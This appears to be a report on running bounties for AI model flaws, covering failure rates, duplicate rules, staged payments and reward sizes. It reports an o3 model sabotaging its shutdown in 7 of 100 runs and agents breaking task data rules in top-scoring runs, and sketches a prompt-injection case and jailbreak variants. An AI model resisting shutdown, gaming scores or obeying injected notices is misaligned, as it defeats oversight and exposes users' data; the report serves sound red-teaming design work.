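Turtayev and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. A sponsor that required the behaviour to appear in at least half of five runs would accept it about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI's rule wouldn't exclude the behaviour, because its threshold applies only when outsiders hijack an agent, and the company states no minimum rate for other harmful actions by its agents.

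The chance of seeing a failure at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, a triager therefore needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a failure occurs in 7% of runs, a triager needs 42 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten runs would miss it almost half the time, so a triager who stopped there would often dismiss a real failure. The figure of 42 is uncertain, because 7 failures in 100 runs are compatible with true rates from about 3%, which would require roughly 100 runs, to 14%, which would require roughly 20. At a rate of 1%, the triager needs 299 runs, and at 0.1%, 2,995.

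Such rates still matter for a product with many users. Angell and colleagues point out that if users send a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer produces an average of one such answer a day. The researchers also asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they took only its most predictable response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

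Selection can also make rare failures more common in practice. Agents broke the task's data rules in only ten of the 312 runs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main repeated experiment, but those ten included the seven highest scores. At that rate, 20 runs have almost an even chance of including at least one violation. A company that kept the highest-scoring program without checking it could easily end up with one that broke the rules.

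Sponsors can estimate low failure rates with fewer runs than simple repetition would need. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how probable it would have been in the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers could use it on their own systems but most contributors could not. Angell and colleagues tested it on answers to single questions, and long agent tasks may be harder. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the requests most likely to produce a bad result in a small test. They report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test.

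As failures become rarer, a larger share of the runs an automated grader flags will be false alarms. If one run in a thousand is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, about ten of every eleven flagged runs will be harmless, even if the grader catches every real failure. A person would have to read each flagged log before the sponsor paid.

### A threshold or a weighted judgement

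As an alternative to a fixed threshold, the sponsor could estimate the expected harm:

expected harm = rate × severity × number of uses

Suppose one failure happens in 60% of 1,000 relevant uses and has a severity of 1, while another happens in 0.1% of ten million uses and has a severity of 10. The expected harm is 600 for the first and 100,000 for the second, but a 50% threshold would accept only the first. Weighting failures by expected harm gives contributors a reason to look for the second. It also avoids rejecting a failure that happens 49% of the time while accepting one that happens 51% of the time.

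A weighted score is harder to apply, though. Contributors rarely know how many people use a feature, so they can't predict whether a failure will qualify. The sponsor has the usage figures but benefits from a low score. Severity is also a judgement, and the choice of scale can determine the result. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. On that scale, one high-severity violation counts the same as four low-severity ones, which would be a poor way to compare a leaked medical record with an unwanted calendar entry. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

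The fixed threshold works better for minor failures, where predictable decisions and easy triage matter more than a precise estimate of harm. For a short published list of grave outcomes, such as a large theft of data or interference with a shutdown, a sponsor should set no minimum rate. It could accept one occurrence verified from a complete log, then use its own runs to estimate how often the failure happens and how urgently it needs a fix. It would still have to check that the failure wasn't contrived. Cattell and colleagues' exception for failures so grave that one case counts supports this division between minor and grave failures.

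## When two reports are the same finding

A report can pass every reproduction test and still earn nothing because someone else reported the same failure first. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both publish rules for recognising duplicates, but most of their examples come from websites, where a triager can compare reports by asking which piece of code needs changing. It is much less clear whether two reports about a language model describe the same flaw.

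### Four tests of sameness

Two reports could count as the same finding if they share an input, a technique, an underlying cause or a fix. These tests can give different answers for the same pair of reports.

Ana emails a fake employer notice that makes an AI agent forward its user's private messages to her. Ben gets the same result by putting a reworded notice in a calendar invitation. The developer finds that Ana's email worked because the model had not been trained to resist fake notices, while Ben's invitation worked because a programming error labelled calendar entries as the user's own instructions. The developer then stops both attacks with a filter that blocks fake employer notices from any source.

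| Test | Question | Ana's and Ben's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same input | Did both contributors give the agent identical text under identical conditions? | No |
| Same technique | Did both use the same method? | Yes, a fake notice from the employer |
| Same underlying cause | Did one defect let both attacks through? | No, one defect was in the model and the other in the software around it |
| Same fix | Does one change stop both attacks? | Yes, the filter |

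A sponsor would pay both contributors under the input test or the cause test, but only the first to report under the technique test or the fix test. The result of the fix test depends on which fix the developer chooses. If the developer had retrained the model and corrected the calendar error, Ana's and Ben's reports would have needed separate fixes.

Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* uses the fix test but doesn't count filters as fixes. A later report is a duplicate if repairing the first flaw removes the need to repair the second, and sponsors should judge this by changes to the underlying code. A filter in front of a website might block ten attacks, but it leaves the faulty code in place, and Bugcrowd expects someone to get around it eventually. By that reasoning, the sponsor should pay both Ana and Ben.

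Similar reports can count as one finding, however many there are, if a single change would fix them all. If all 50 pages of a website lack protection against forged requests, one change may protect every page, and Bugcrowd would then reward only the first report. If only five of the pages lacked it, Bugcrowd would treat each of the five as a separate finding.

When many reports point to one widespread problem, HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* tells sponsors to pay the first three in full, then consider a single bonus for the rest. At $1,000 per finding, 50 reports of the missing protection would earn $1,000 in total under Bugcrowd's guide, but $3,000 and perhaps a bonus under HackerOne's.

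### Endless variants and partial repairs

Someone with one working jailbreak can often make many more by rewording it. A sponsor that treats every different input as a new finding could then pay for the same idea hundreds of times.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that had this problem. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure, but many participants sent single prompts that had made the model fail. To encourage them, the judges added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks, and ten of them would earn as much as one systematic flaw. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single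 jailbreaks.

McGregor and colleagues still recommend limited recognition for single examples. One security engineer first submitted individual jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the judges rejected them. The $50 rewards kept him participating, and he later won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

Retraining makes the fix test harder to apply, because it may remove some variants and leave others. Suppose a sponsor receives two versions of a jailbreak that each work 60% of the time. After retraining, one works 1% of the time and the other 30%. It is unclear whether this counts as the same fix for both. Retraining could also happen to stop an unrelated jailbreak, which the fix test would then wrongly count as a duplicate. And the sponsor would have to wait for the new model before deciding whom to pay.

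Under HackerOne's standards, a way around a fix is a new vulnerability and earns a new reward. This gives software companies a reason to fix the underlying cause. With an AI model, the same rule could make the sponsor pay for the same technique after every update, since retraining may never stop all its variants. Contributors would also have a reason to save variants until the developer declared the first one resolved. HackerOne forbids such stockpiling, but a sponsor would struggle to prove that a contributor had found a variant months before reporting it.

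Sameness can also be a matter of degree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into components and ignores any that all the jailbreaks share. It then scores the similarity of two jailbreaks as

ρ = (number of components in both) / (number of components in either)

and calculates the effective number of distinct jailbreaks as

N = (Σw)² / ΣΣ wᵤwᵥρᵤᵥ

where w is the weight of each jailbreak and the double sum runs over every pair, including each jailbreak paired with itself. If n jailbreaks have equal weights and every two of them have the same similarity ρ, this becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten jailbreaks with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.2, while ten with nothing in common count as ten. The formula helps researchers avoid exaggerating how many attacks they have tested. It would work less well as a pay scale, because contributors could add useless components to make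 their jailbreaks look different.

Technique is the most practical test for an initial decision on payment, because a triager can compare techniques when a report arrives but may not know the cause or the fix for months. The sponsor can pay more later if a report turns out to need its own repair, as Ben's would. The DEF CON judges also avoided waiting for a repair, by asking whether a report justified a change to OLMo's documentation. A second report of the same weakness would rarely justify another change.

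### Racing to be first

Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a contributor qualifies for a reward only if she is the first to report an unknown issue and the report leads to a code or configuration change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign also reserved its main reward for whoever succeeded first, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes.

Paying only the first reporter is simple and limits what each flaw costs the sponsor, but it discourages careful work. If someone else has a 10% chance each day of reporting the same failure, a contributor who spends five more days testing it has a 41% chance of losing the reward. This gives her a strong incentive to report the failure after seeing it once, even though the sponsor may need 20 or 100 runs to estimate how often it occurs.

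Bugcrowd tries to prevent people from claiming credit for a flaw with an incomplete report. Under its *Code of Conduct*, it closes reports that lack a description, proof and replication steps, and the contributor must submit them again. A report of a failure that happened by chance in a single run could still meet these requirements. Sponsors of AI bounties could reduce the pressure to report first by treating complete reports that arrive within perhaps three days of each other as simultaneous.

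A contributor whose report is rejected as a duplicate may also be unable to check that it is one. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets the sponsor either show her the original report or give her only its number. A sponsor that can't share the original could at least give her its date and a short summary. Bugcrowd's disclosure rules also cover duplicates, so a contributor who earns nothing may still need permission to publish her work.

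Paying per report also encourages contributors to split one problem into several reports. Under HackerOne's standards, someone who discovers a widespread problem could earn three full rewards by reporting three examples separately. HackerOne suggests a bonus for a later report that lists most or all of the affected places, but the bonus is discretionary, so contributors may still be safer filing separate reports.

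### Paying for duplicates and publishing known flaws

If everyone who reports a flaw before the sponsor repairs it gets an equal share of the reward, the second person to report it earns as much as the first, so contributors have little reason to race. However, the sponsor can't calculate the shares until it has repaired the flaw, so the first contributor has to wait for her money. Equal shares also tempt contributors to report the same flaw through fake accounts.

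GitLab pays for a duplicate report if it shows that the flaw has a higher impact than first reported. The second reporter receives the difference between the reward for the new severity and what the first reporter got. If the first reporter earned $1,000 for a flaw that turns out to be worth $5,000, the second receives $4,000. This gives people a reason to keep investigating a flaw after someone has reported it, and it makes a hasty first report less profitable.

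Sponsors can reward duplicate reports with recognition, which costs them less than cash. HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program* makes the first five duplicates of a vulnerability eligible for points, and also offers licences and merchandise. Such rewards may make a contributor feel she hasn't wasted her time, but they won't pay for a month of work.

Sponsors can also prevent duplicates by publishing what they already know. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so that participants can see what judges accept and what others have found. Without such a list, contributors have to guess which findings a sponsor will reject. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty excludes issues that are widely known or easy to find, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. Contributors can search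 for earlier accounts of a flaw, but they can't tell whether OpenAI will consider it easy to find.

A detailed list of jailbreaks that still work would help attackers, so a sponsor may have to publish only broad categories. The sponsor would then need to say whether a new example in a listed category can still earn a reward. Otherwise contributors might avoid the category or submit small variations on known jailbreaks.

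A finding on one developer's list may still be new to another developer. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many companies' systems and that companies don't normally share the reports they receive. Whoever finds such a flaw has to report it to each company separately. Several sponsors could then pay for the same technique, which is reasonable if each must repair its own model.

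### Scoring novelty in the gpt-oss-20b contest

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that people could download and run themselves, and launched a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to find new flaws in it. Teams had three weeks to compete for a share of $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). They could submit up to five distinct issues, with a detailed report that others could reproduce. Judges from several AI laboratories, including OpenAI, were to score submissions on severity, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility, among other things.

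The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant, ndurner, gives a similar number of entries and adds that fifteen teams, including prize winners and honorable mentions, presented their work at a closing workshop. The AI governance company Holistic AI announced that the judges had chosen its entry as one of the top ten. If ten winners split the prize money equally, each would receive $50,000, but only about one entry in 60 would win.

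A contest with a deadline removes much of the pressure to report first. In OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, teams could spend the full three weeks gathering evidence, and a limit of five issues restricted how far they could split one cause into several claims. But the challenge also scored novelty, and Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, objects that OpenAI asked for undiscovered vulnerabilities without making clear which ones were already known or whether anyone had addressed them.

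Teams also couldn't know what their rivals would submit. If two teams find the same flaw independently, a judge might reasonably give both a lower score for novelty. But the overlap suggests that attackers could find the flaw too, which makes repairing it more urgent. Novelty scores are useful for encouraging people to explore, but a sponsor shouldn't use them to decide what to repair first.

### Automatic duplicate detection

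A triager can't compare every new report with thousands of old ones by hand. Bugcrowd uses machine learning to find likely duplicates, and people check the results. One way to do this is with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings have similar numbers. *GPTrace* (2025) uses language-model embeddings to find duplicates among software crashes. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is

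similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The software can flag every pair above a chosen threshold, or use a clustering algorithm to sort the reports into groups.

If the similarity threshold is low, the software will merge distinct findings. A contributor may then lose her reward, and the developer may leave a flaw unrepaired because it thinks it has already dealt with the problem. A high threshold will miss reworded copies, so the sponsor may pay twice for the same finding.

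Different findings can also produce similar reports. Ana's and Ben's reports both describe a fake notice and stolen messages, so software would probably group them and might hide the calendar error. The software could miss a true duplicate if one contributor described the harm and another described the mechanism, or if someone used a language model to rewrite a copied report. Clustering can make wrong merges worse, because an algorithm that joins every similar pair will group reports A and C if both resemble B, even if A and C have little in common.

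Even a tiny error rate can produce false matches when there are many comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of distinct reports. If it compares a completely new report with 1,000 old ones, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one false match. The software can help by suggesting which old reports a triager should read, but it shouldn't reject reports on its own.

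Accuracy figures for duplicate detection can be misleading. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests whether an automated judge can recognise duplicates among 48 reports of ten software defects. The reports form 1,128 pairs. If the reports are spread as evenly as possible among the defects, only 92 pairs are duplicates, so software that labelled every pair distinct would be right 92% of the time. A sponsor should ask how many duplicates the software misses and how many distinct reports it merges. It should also ask for results on model failures, because a crash can leave a record of where the program stopped, while a jailbreak transcript may contain no comparable clue to the cause.

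### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicates can help a sponsor estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations.

Suppose two groups test a model independently. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with six in common. The first group therefore found six of the second group's 15 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the model, its 20 flaws imply a total of 50:

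N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each group found and m is the number in common. Together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 21 unfound. With such a small overlap, the estimate is rough. Five flaws in common would give a total of 60, and seven would give about 43.

The estimate will usually be too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, ten easy and 90 hard. The first group finds 80% of the easy flaws and about 13% of the hard ones, and the second finds 60% and 10%. On average, they would again find 20 and 15 flaws, with six in common. The formula would still give a total of 50, implying that 21 flaws remained unfound, when the actual number would be 71.

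Groups that learn from the same published jailbreaks will also overlap more than independent groups would, which lowers the estimate further. A public list of known flaws can raise the estimate, because the second group will overlap less with the first if it avoids everything on the list. Paying only the first reporter can also raise it, because contributors have little reason to submit a flaw they know someone else has reported.

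The estimate also depends on the test for duplicates. If the sponsor required identical inputs and recognised only two of the six shared flaws, the estimate would rise from 50 to 150. The sponsor also has to remove contributors' own repeat submissions. Anthropic, for example, excluded two of 113 jailbreak reports from an analysis because resubmissions had replaced them. To get a usable estimate, a sponsor should choose its test in advance, keep each group's reports secret from the other until both have finished, and pay each group for everything it finds.

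## How much to pay, and when

A duplicate is only one of the reasons a contributor can finish a piece of work and earn nothing. The sponsor may decide that a test task is too easy, too much like others it already has, or badly built, and by then she has done the work. Before she starts, she has to weigh the expected reward against that cost:

expected gain = p × R − C

where p is the chance that the sponsor accepts the work, R the reward and C the cost of doing it.

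If a task costs a contributor $1,500 to build and has a 40% chance of being accepted and earning $3,000, she can expect to lose $300 on average (0.4 × $3,000 − $1,500). Although the reward is twice the cost, she would need a 50% chance of acceptance to break even. Contributors who judge their chances accurately will stay away, which leaves the sponsor with those who overrate their work.

Now suppose the sponsor pays in stages. The contributor first writes a specification, a detailed plan of the task, which takes $200 worth of work. The sponsor approves 40% of specifications and pays $200 for each. She then spends the remaining $1,300 on the build, which has a 90% chance of acceptance. Her expected gain is

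−200 + 0.4 × (200 + 0.9 × 3,000 − 1,300) = $440

The job still costs $1,500, and her chance of the main reward has fallen slightly, to 36%. She gains because six times out of ten she learns that the sponsor isn't interested before she spends the $1,300, which saves her $780 on average. This early answer is worth much more to her than the $200 payment for the specification, which adds only $80 to her expected gain. Without that payment, she would still expect to gain $360.

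Stages also save the sponsor money. It pays an average of $3,222 for each task it accepts, including what it pays for specifications. Without stages, it would have to offer a reward of $4,850 to give the contributor the same $440 gain. But the sponsor has to read every specification, and its approval of a specification has to predict whether it will accept the finished task. If it approved 40% of specifications more or less at random and then accepted only 40% of the builds, the contributor would lose $160 on average.

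### METR's task bounty

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid for test tasks. Its *Bounty* asked for tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, and ideally more than 20. One example was programming a web version of an obscure board game. A finished task included the instructions, the files the agent would need and a way to score the result.

METR paid least for ideas. If it turned someone's idea into a full specification, that person got a 10% chance of $200. This was worth $20 on average, but METR had to make only a tenth as many payments as if it had given everyone $20. It paid $200 for a specification that met its requirements and that its staff were excited about. The contributor had to describe the set-up, the steps to a solution, the scoring and the time a person would need.

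From February 2024, METR paid three times the estimated cost of hiring someone to solve a finished task, plus a bonus for qualities such as relevance to dangerous uses. If an engineer earning $100 an hour would need ten hours, the base price was $3,000, and a 50% bonus would bring it to $4,500. METR set the price when it approved the task's specification, so contributors knew it before doing most of the work. Contributors who felt confident could skip the specification, but they then risked building the task without an agreed price.

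The price for a task depended on what METR already had. When a puzzle designer asked how many similar tasks it might want, METR said it would take at least ten, and perhaps 50 if they were diverse, but at those numbers would pay closer to $1,000 for each additional one.

METR regarded quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing submissions. An agent might fail because a file was missing, or succeed through a shortcut nobody had noticed. The contributor had to find a second person to test the task, and both had to keep the task off the public web. METR's *Quality Assurance* required the tester to have skill in the field and no inside knowledge of the solution, and to log progress about every half hour. The contributor and tester could divide the bounty as they liked. METR waived the full test for tasks with an existing record, such as a homework assignment the contributor had once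 completed, and accepted a shorter test for tasks that would take too long.

Under this arrangement, the contributor pays for much of the checking instead of the sponsor, and she pays before she knows whether METR will accept the task. If a tester needs ten hours and charges $100 an hour, the test alone costs $1,000, a third of a $3,000 reward.

METR later simplified its price to at least $300 for each hour a professional would need, with a bonus of up to 50%. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count, and repeated steps could earn less. METR reported that it had paid more than $100,000, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks at the base rate. On 18 November 2024, METR stopped accepting new submissions. The announcement, *Pausing the Bounty*, gave no reason, but invited people to send in ideas or apply for contract work building tasks. Under a contract, METR would bear more of the risk that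 a task turned out to be useless, but it could choose the builders and correct them as they worked.

### Paying for reported hours

Under the later terms, METR based its time estimates on the contributor's test run, its own run, or both. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes how this worked for one task in the bounty. HCAST is a collection of METR's tasks. abstractapplic, who built the task, had to recruit and manage the tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. At $300 an hour, three extra hours would be worth $900. abstractapplic is sure that neither of them exaggerated, but was still uneasy about the incentive.

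METR also used the reported hours in its research. Its paper on long tasks compares AI agents by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, so an inflated timesheet could have distorted the research as well as raising the bill. For most of the tasks in the paper, METR had paid people to attempt them under observation. None of these people completed abstractapplic's task, so METR relied mainly on the tester's hours. Its published data gave 18 hours for the easy version and ten for the hard version.

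When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis without the estimated times, the trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well, or most of the tasks with estimated times may have been so hard that no agent completed them, so their exact length made little difference. If the second explanation is right, errors in the estimates could start to affect the trend once agents can complete those tasks.

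Timing people independently can underestimate how long a task takes, and it is expensive. METR usually capped the observed attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones, which leaves out slow solvers. A task that takes people one to 100 hours could then appear to take about as long as one that takes them one to ten. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's authors, replied to abstractapplic that METR had spent over $150,000 on timed attempts, in addition to the bounty.

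A sponsor has less expensive ways to weaken the incentive to exaggerate. It can fix the price when it approves the specification, as METR did at first, so that nobody gains by dragging out the test. The author can still gain by putting a high estimate in the specification, but the sponsor can compare that estimate with similar tasks before committing any money. The sponsor could also choose the tester itself and pay them a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

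### The UK institute's two stages

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, opened a similar bounty in late 2024, with guidance from METR. AISI wanted tests of whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted agent scaffolds, the software that connects a model to tools and helps it recover from errors.

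In the first stage, applicants submitted only a design. If the design passed, AISI promised the applicant £2,000 for computing costs before the build began, and the main reward if the finished work met its criteria. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, announced the scheme and left the size of the main reward to AISI's discretion, so an applicant could not have filled in R in the formula above. AISI later indicated a reward of £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task, and offered to tell applicants as early as possible how likely they were to be paid.

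| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | An idea or a specification | A design |
| Payment before the build | $200 for an approved specification | £2,000 for computing |
| Basis of the main reward | Time a professional would need to solve the task | Time needed to develop it, and quality |
| Rate | At least $300 an hour, with a bonus of up to 50% | Roughly £100–200 an hour |

The £2,000 covered only part of applicants' risk. Someone who spent 50 hours on a build that AISI then refused would have recovered their computing costs but gone unpaid for work worth £7,500 at the middle of the indicated range. AISI also reduced this risk by promising repeated feedback during the build.

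The two bases for the main reward also encourage different behaviour. METR's favours a contributor who can quickly write a task that takes a long time to solve, and METR pays no more if she works slowly. AISI's comes closer to covering her costs, so it suits tasks that take a lot of work to build. But it gives her less reason to be efficient, and AISI has to judge how many hours the work should have taken.

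Stages save effort only if contributors know what each one requires. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) describes how its author found the bounty two days before a deadline. The author installed AISI's testing software and ran sample code before noticing that the first stage called for a design and no code. Even then, the author did not know how large a test had to be, or whether a few prompts that made a model fail would be enough.

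AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks, to 14 December, because more people were interested than it had expected. It does not appear to have published how many applied, how many tests it accepted or what it paid. A procurement notice from DSIT (2025), AISI's parent department, records a £2.3 million contract with Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The contract ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, and AISI's final deadline for bounty work was 15 March, so the fund may well have paid for the bounty. But the notice doesn't name the bounty and also mentions research on refusals and jailbreaks, so the £2.3 million can't be used to estimate what contributors earned.

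Like METR, AISI went on to buy work under contract. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, agreed on 1 July 2025, for research and evaluations. Eighteen organisations bid, and quality counted for 70% of the score. The 17 losing bidders went unpaid for their proposals, much as a contributor does when a sponsor rejects her specification, but the winner did not have to finish the research before it was entitled to payment. AISI may have wanted work better suited to a long contract, so the contract doesn't prove that the bounty disappointed it.

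### Holding back part of the reward

A specification fee pays the contributor early, but a sponsor can also hold back part of the reward until the finding has survived later checks. This is useful when mistakes take time to appear, as they do with a wrong answer key or a scoring program that fails on unusual answers. METR's reduced rate for untested steps is similar. METR paid in full for parts of a task with evidence that they worked, and sometimes paid less for the rest. Contributors could avoid the reduction by testing more, but they could not recover the difference if the untested parts later proved to work.

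Suppose a sponsor holds back $1,000 of a $3,000 reward for six months and pays it only if the task survives that long. If 80% of accepted tasks do, the contributor loses $200 on average. The sponsor could make up for this by raising the held-back part to $1,250, since 80% of $1,250 is $1,000. It would then spend the same on average as if it had paid the full $3,000 at once, so it gains only if the delay leads contributors to do better work. It might, because contributors would have a reason to test more. If an extra round of testing costs a contributor $150 and raises the chance of survival from 80% to 95%, it earns her another $187.50 on average. It would earn her nothing if she had already been paid in full.

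The objection to holding money back is that it moves the sponsor's risk to the contributor. A task can become useless because a new model solves it easily or because the sponsor lets it leak, and she can't prevent either. The sponsor can spread such losses over hundreds of findings, while the contributor may have only one. Raising the held-back part to $1,250 compensates her on average but doesn't help if she needs the money for rent. The sponsor also usually decides whether the finding has survived, and saves $1,250 each time it decides against her.

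The objection is right about risks that the contributor can't control, but it is much weaker for defects that were already in the work when she submitted it. A sponsor should therefore hold money back only for such defects, list its checks in advance, and pay automatically if it has found none by a fixed date. A jailbreak that worked at submission should earn its full reward even if the developer blocks it a week later.

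### What larger rewards bring in

The best evidence on the size of rewards comes from conventional software. In July 2024, Google raised rewards in its main bounty programme after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive products, called tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who all worked with Google's research division, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 people, and 367 more vulnerabilities from two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

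The number of vulnerabilities per month rose by about 13, or 37%. A sudden jump in July 2024 would be better evidence that the rewards caused the increase. The estimated jump was ten per month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been none.

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. Tier 0 vulnerabilities rose by three a month, and the estimated jump of 2.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase in any type.

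Wang and colleagues also estimated the *elasticity* of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of vulnerabilities.

| Type of vulnerability | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
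| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports ("high merit") | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For tier 0, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32.4, which is too wide to set a price by. The averages are also of what Google actually paid, which rises when better reports come in, even if the price list stays the same. The elasticities therefore reflect changes in what people submitted as well as the effect of prices.

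A low elasticity makes each additional finding expensive, because the sponsor also pays more for findings it would have received anyway. Based on the figures in the table, Google's monthly spending on high and critical vulnerabilities rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, while the number reported rose by 5.5 a month. Each additional vulnerability cost around $17,000, more than twice the new average reward. That could still be worth paying for a flaw that exposes millions of accounts.

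The number of newcomers per month stayed roughly constant after the rewards rose. But a small group of these newcomers found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and people already in the programme contributed more of the most valuable reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are incidental researchers, who report a flaw they happen to notice and care little about the exact sum. Professionals choose where to work partly by what it pays. Some of Google's gain may therefore have come from researchers who would otherwise have worked on other companies' programmes, but the data could not show whether this happened.

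Because the study looks at one company's decision rather than an experiment, something else that changed in July 2024 could have affected the results. The study ends before AI tools became widespread in bug hunting. It also counts only confirmed vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether higher rewards brought in more worthless reports too. For AI bounties, it supports raising the top rewards before the ordinary ones, if extra effort leads to better findings. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on paid online tasks in which higher pay worked when workers believed effort would improve their results. A contributor who thinks success with jailbreaks is mostly luck may not search any harder for $50,000 than for $25,000.

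### Planting flaws to motivate the search

Contributors may also stay away because there might be nothing to find. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose that the sponsor plant a flaw in its own system and offer a prize for finding it. Finding the planted flaw has no value to the sponsor, but people who look for it may find real ones.

In their model, each real flaw exists with some probability μ, independently of the others. Each contributor knows her own cost of searching and cares only about her average gain. She either searches or doesn't. If she searches, she pays the full cost and has a fixed chance of finding each flaw. When several people find the same flaw, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize. Her expected reward is

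Σ v μ Φ + Σ vₐ Φₐ

where v is the prize for a real flaw, vₐ the prize for a planted one, and Φ and Φₐ are her chances of winning each prize if the flaw exists. She searches if this sum exceeds her cost. The second term has no μ because a planted flaw certainly exists, so a dollar promised for it attracts more people than a dollar promised for an equally difficult real flaw that may not be there.

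Suppose a sponsor has $1,000 and invites one contributor, who would spend $300 on the search. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists and, if it does, a 20% chance that she would find it. If the sponsor offers all $1,000 for the real flaw, her expected reward is $100 and she declines. If it offers $750 for the real flaw and $250 for a planted one that she is sure to find, her expected reward is $325 and she searches.

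The sponsor could have produced the same $325 without planting anything by offering $3,250 for the real flaw. Its average payment would be the same, but it would need to have $3,250 available. Planting therefore helps a sponsor whose budget is too small to attract as much searching as it wants. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that planting is most likely to help when the sponsor places a high value on real flaws, when such flaws probably exist, or when the budget is low. They also show that one planted flaw is enough, because its only purpose is to draw people in and the one that is easiest to find does that at the lowest cost.

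They reach a similar result for a programme open to an unlimited crowd. Only people with the lowest search costs take part, and the expected number of searchers approaches a finite value, κ, as the crowd grows. If each searcher would find a real flaw with probability q, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − e^(−qκ). With five searchers on average and a 20% chance for each, that is 63%. Once the crowd is large, inviting more people barely raises this chance, but a larger prize budget can raise it by increasing κ.

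The result depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who searches will look for every flaw. In practice, a contributor could find the easy planted flaw, collect $250 and stop searching. A sponsor could discourage this by making the planted flaw about as hard to find as a real one, but it would then have to promise a larger prize to attract as many people.

A sponsor could also use harder planted flaws to estimate how thorough the search was. Suppose it slipped 20 wrong answers into a batch of test questions and paid reviewers for each error they found. It could confirm those 20 with almost no effort because it already knew where they were. If the reviewers found only ten of them, they probably missed about half of the real errors too, as long as the planted ones were no easier to spot.

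## Contrived and invented failures

Contributors, like sponsors, can plant flaws. Rerunning a contrived failure will often confirm it, so the sponsor needs other ways to find out how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the contributor.

### From ordinary use to invention

Reports fall on a scale according to how much the contributor did to bring the failure about.

| Kind of report | What happened | Evidence that places a report here |
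|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Someone met the failure while using the system for a real purpose | A full log and system prompt, plus traces the contributor doesn't control, such as something the agent posted publicly |
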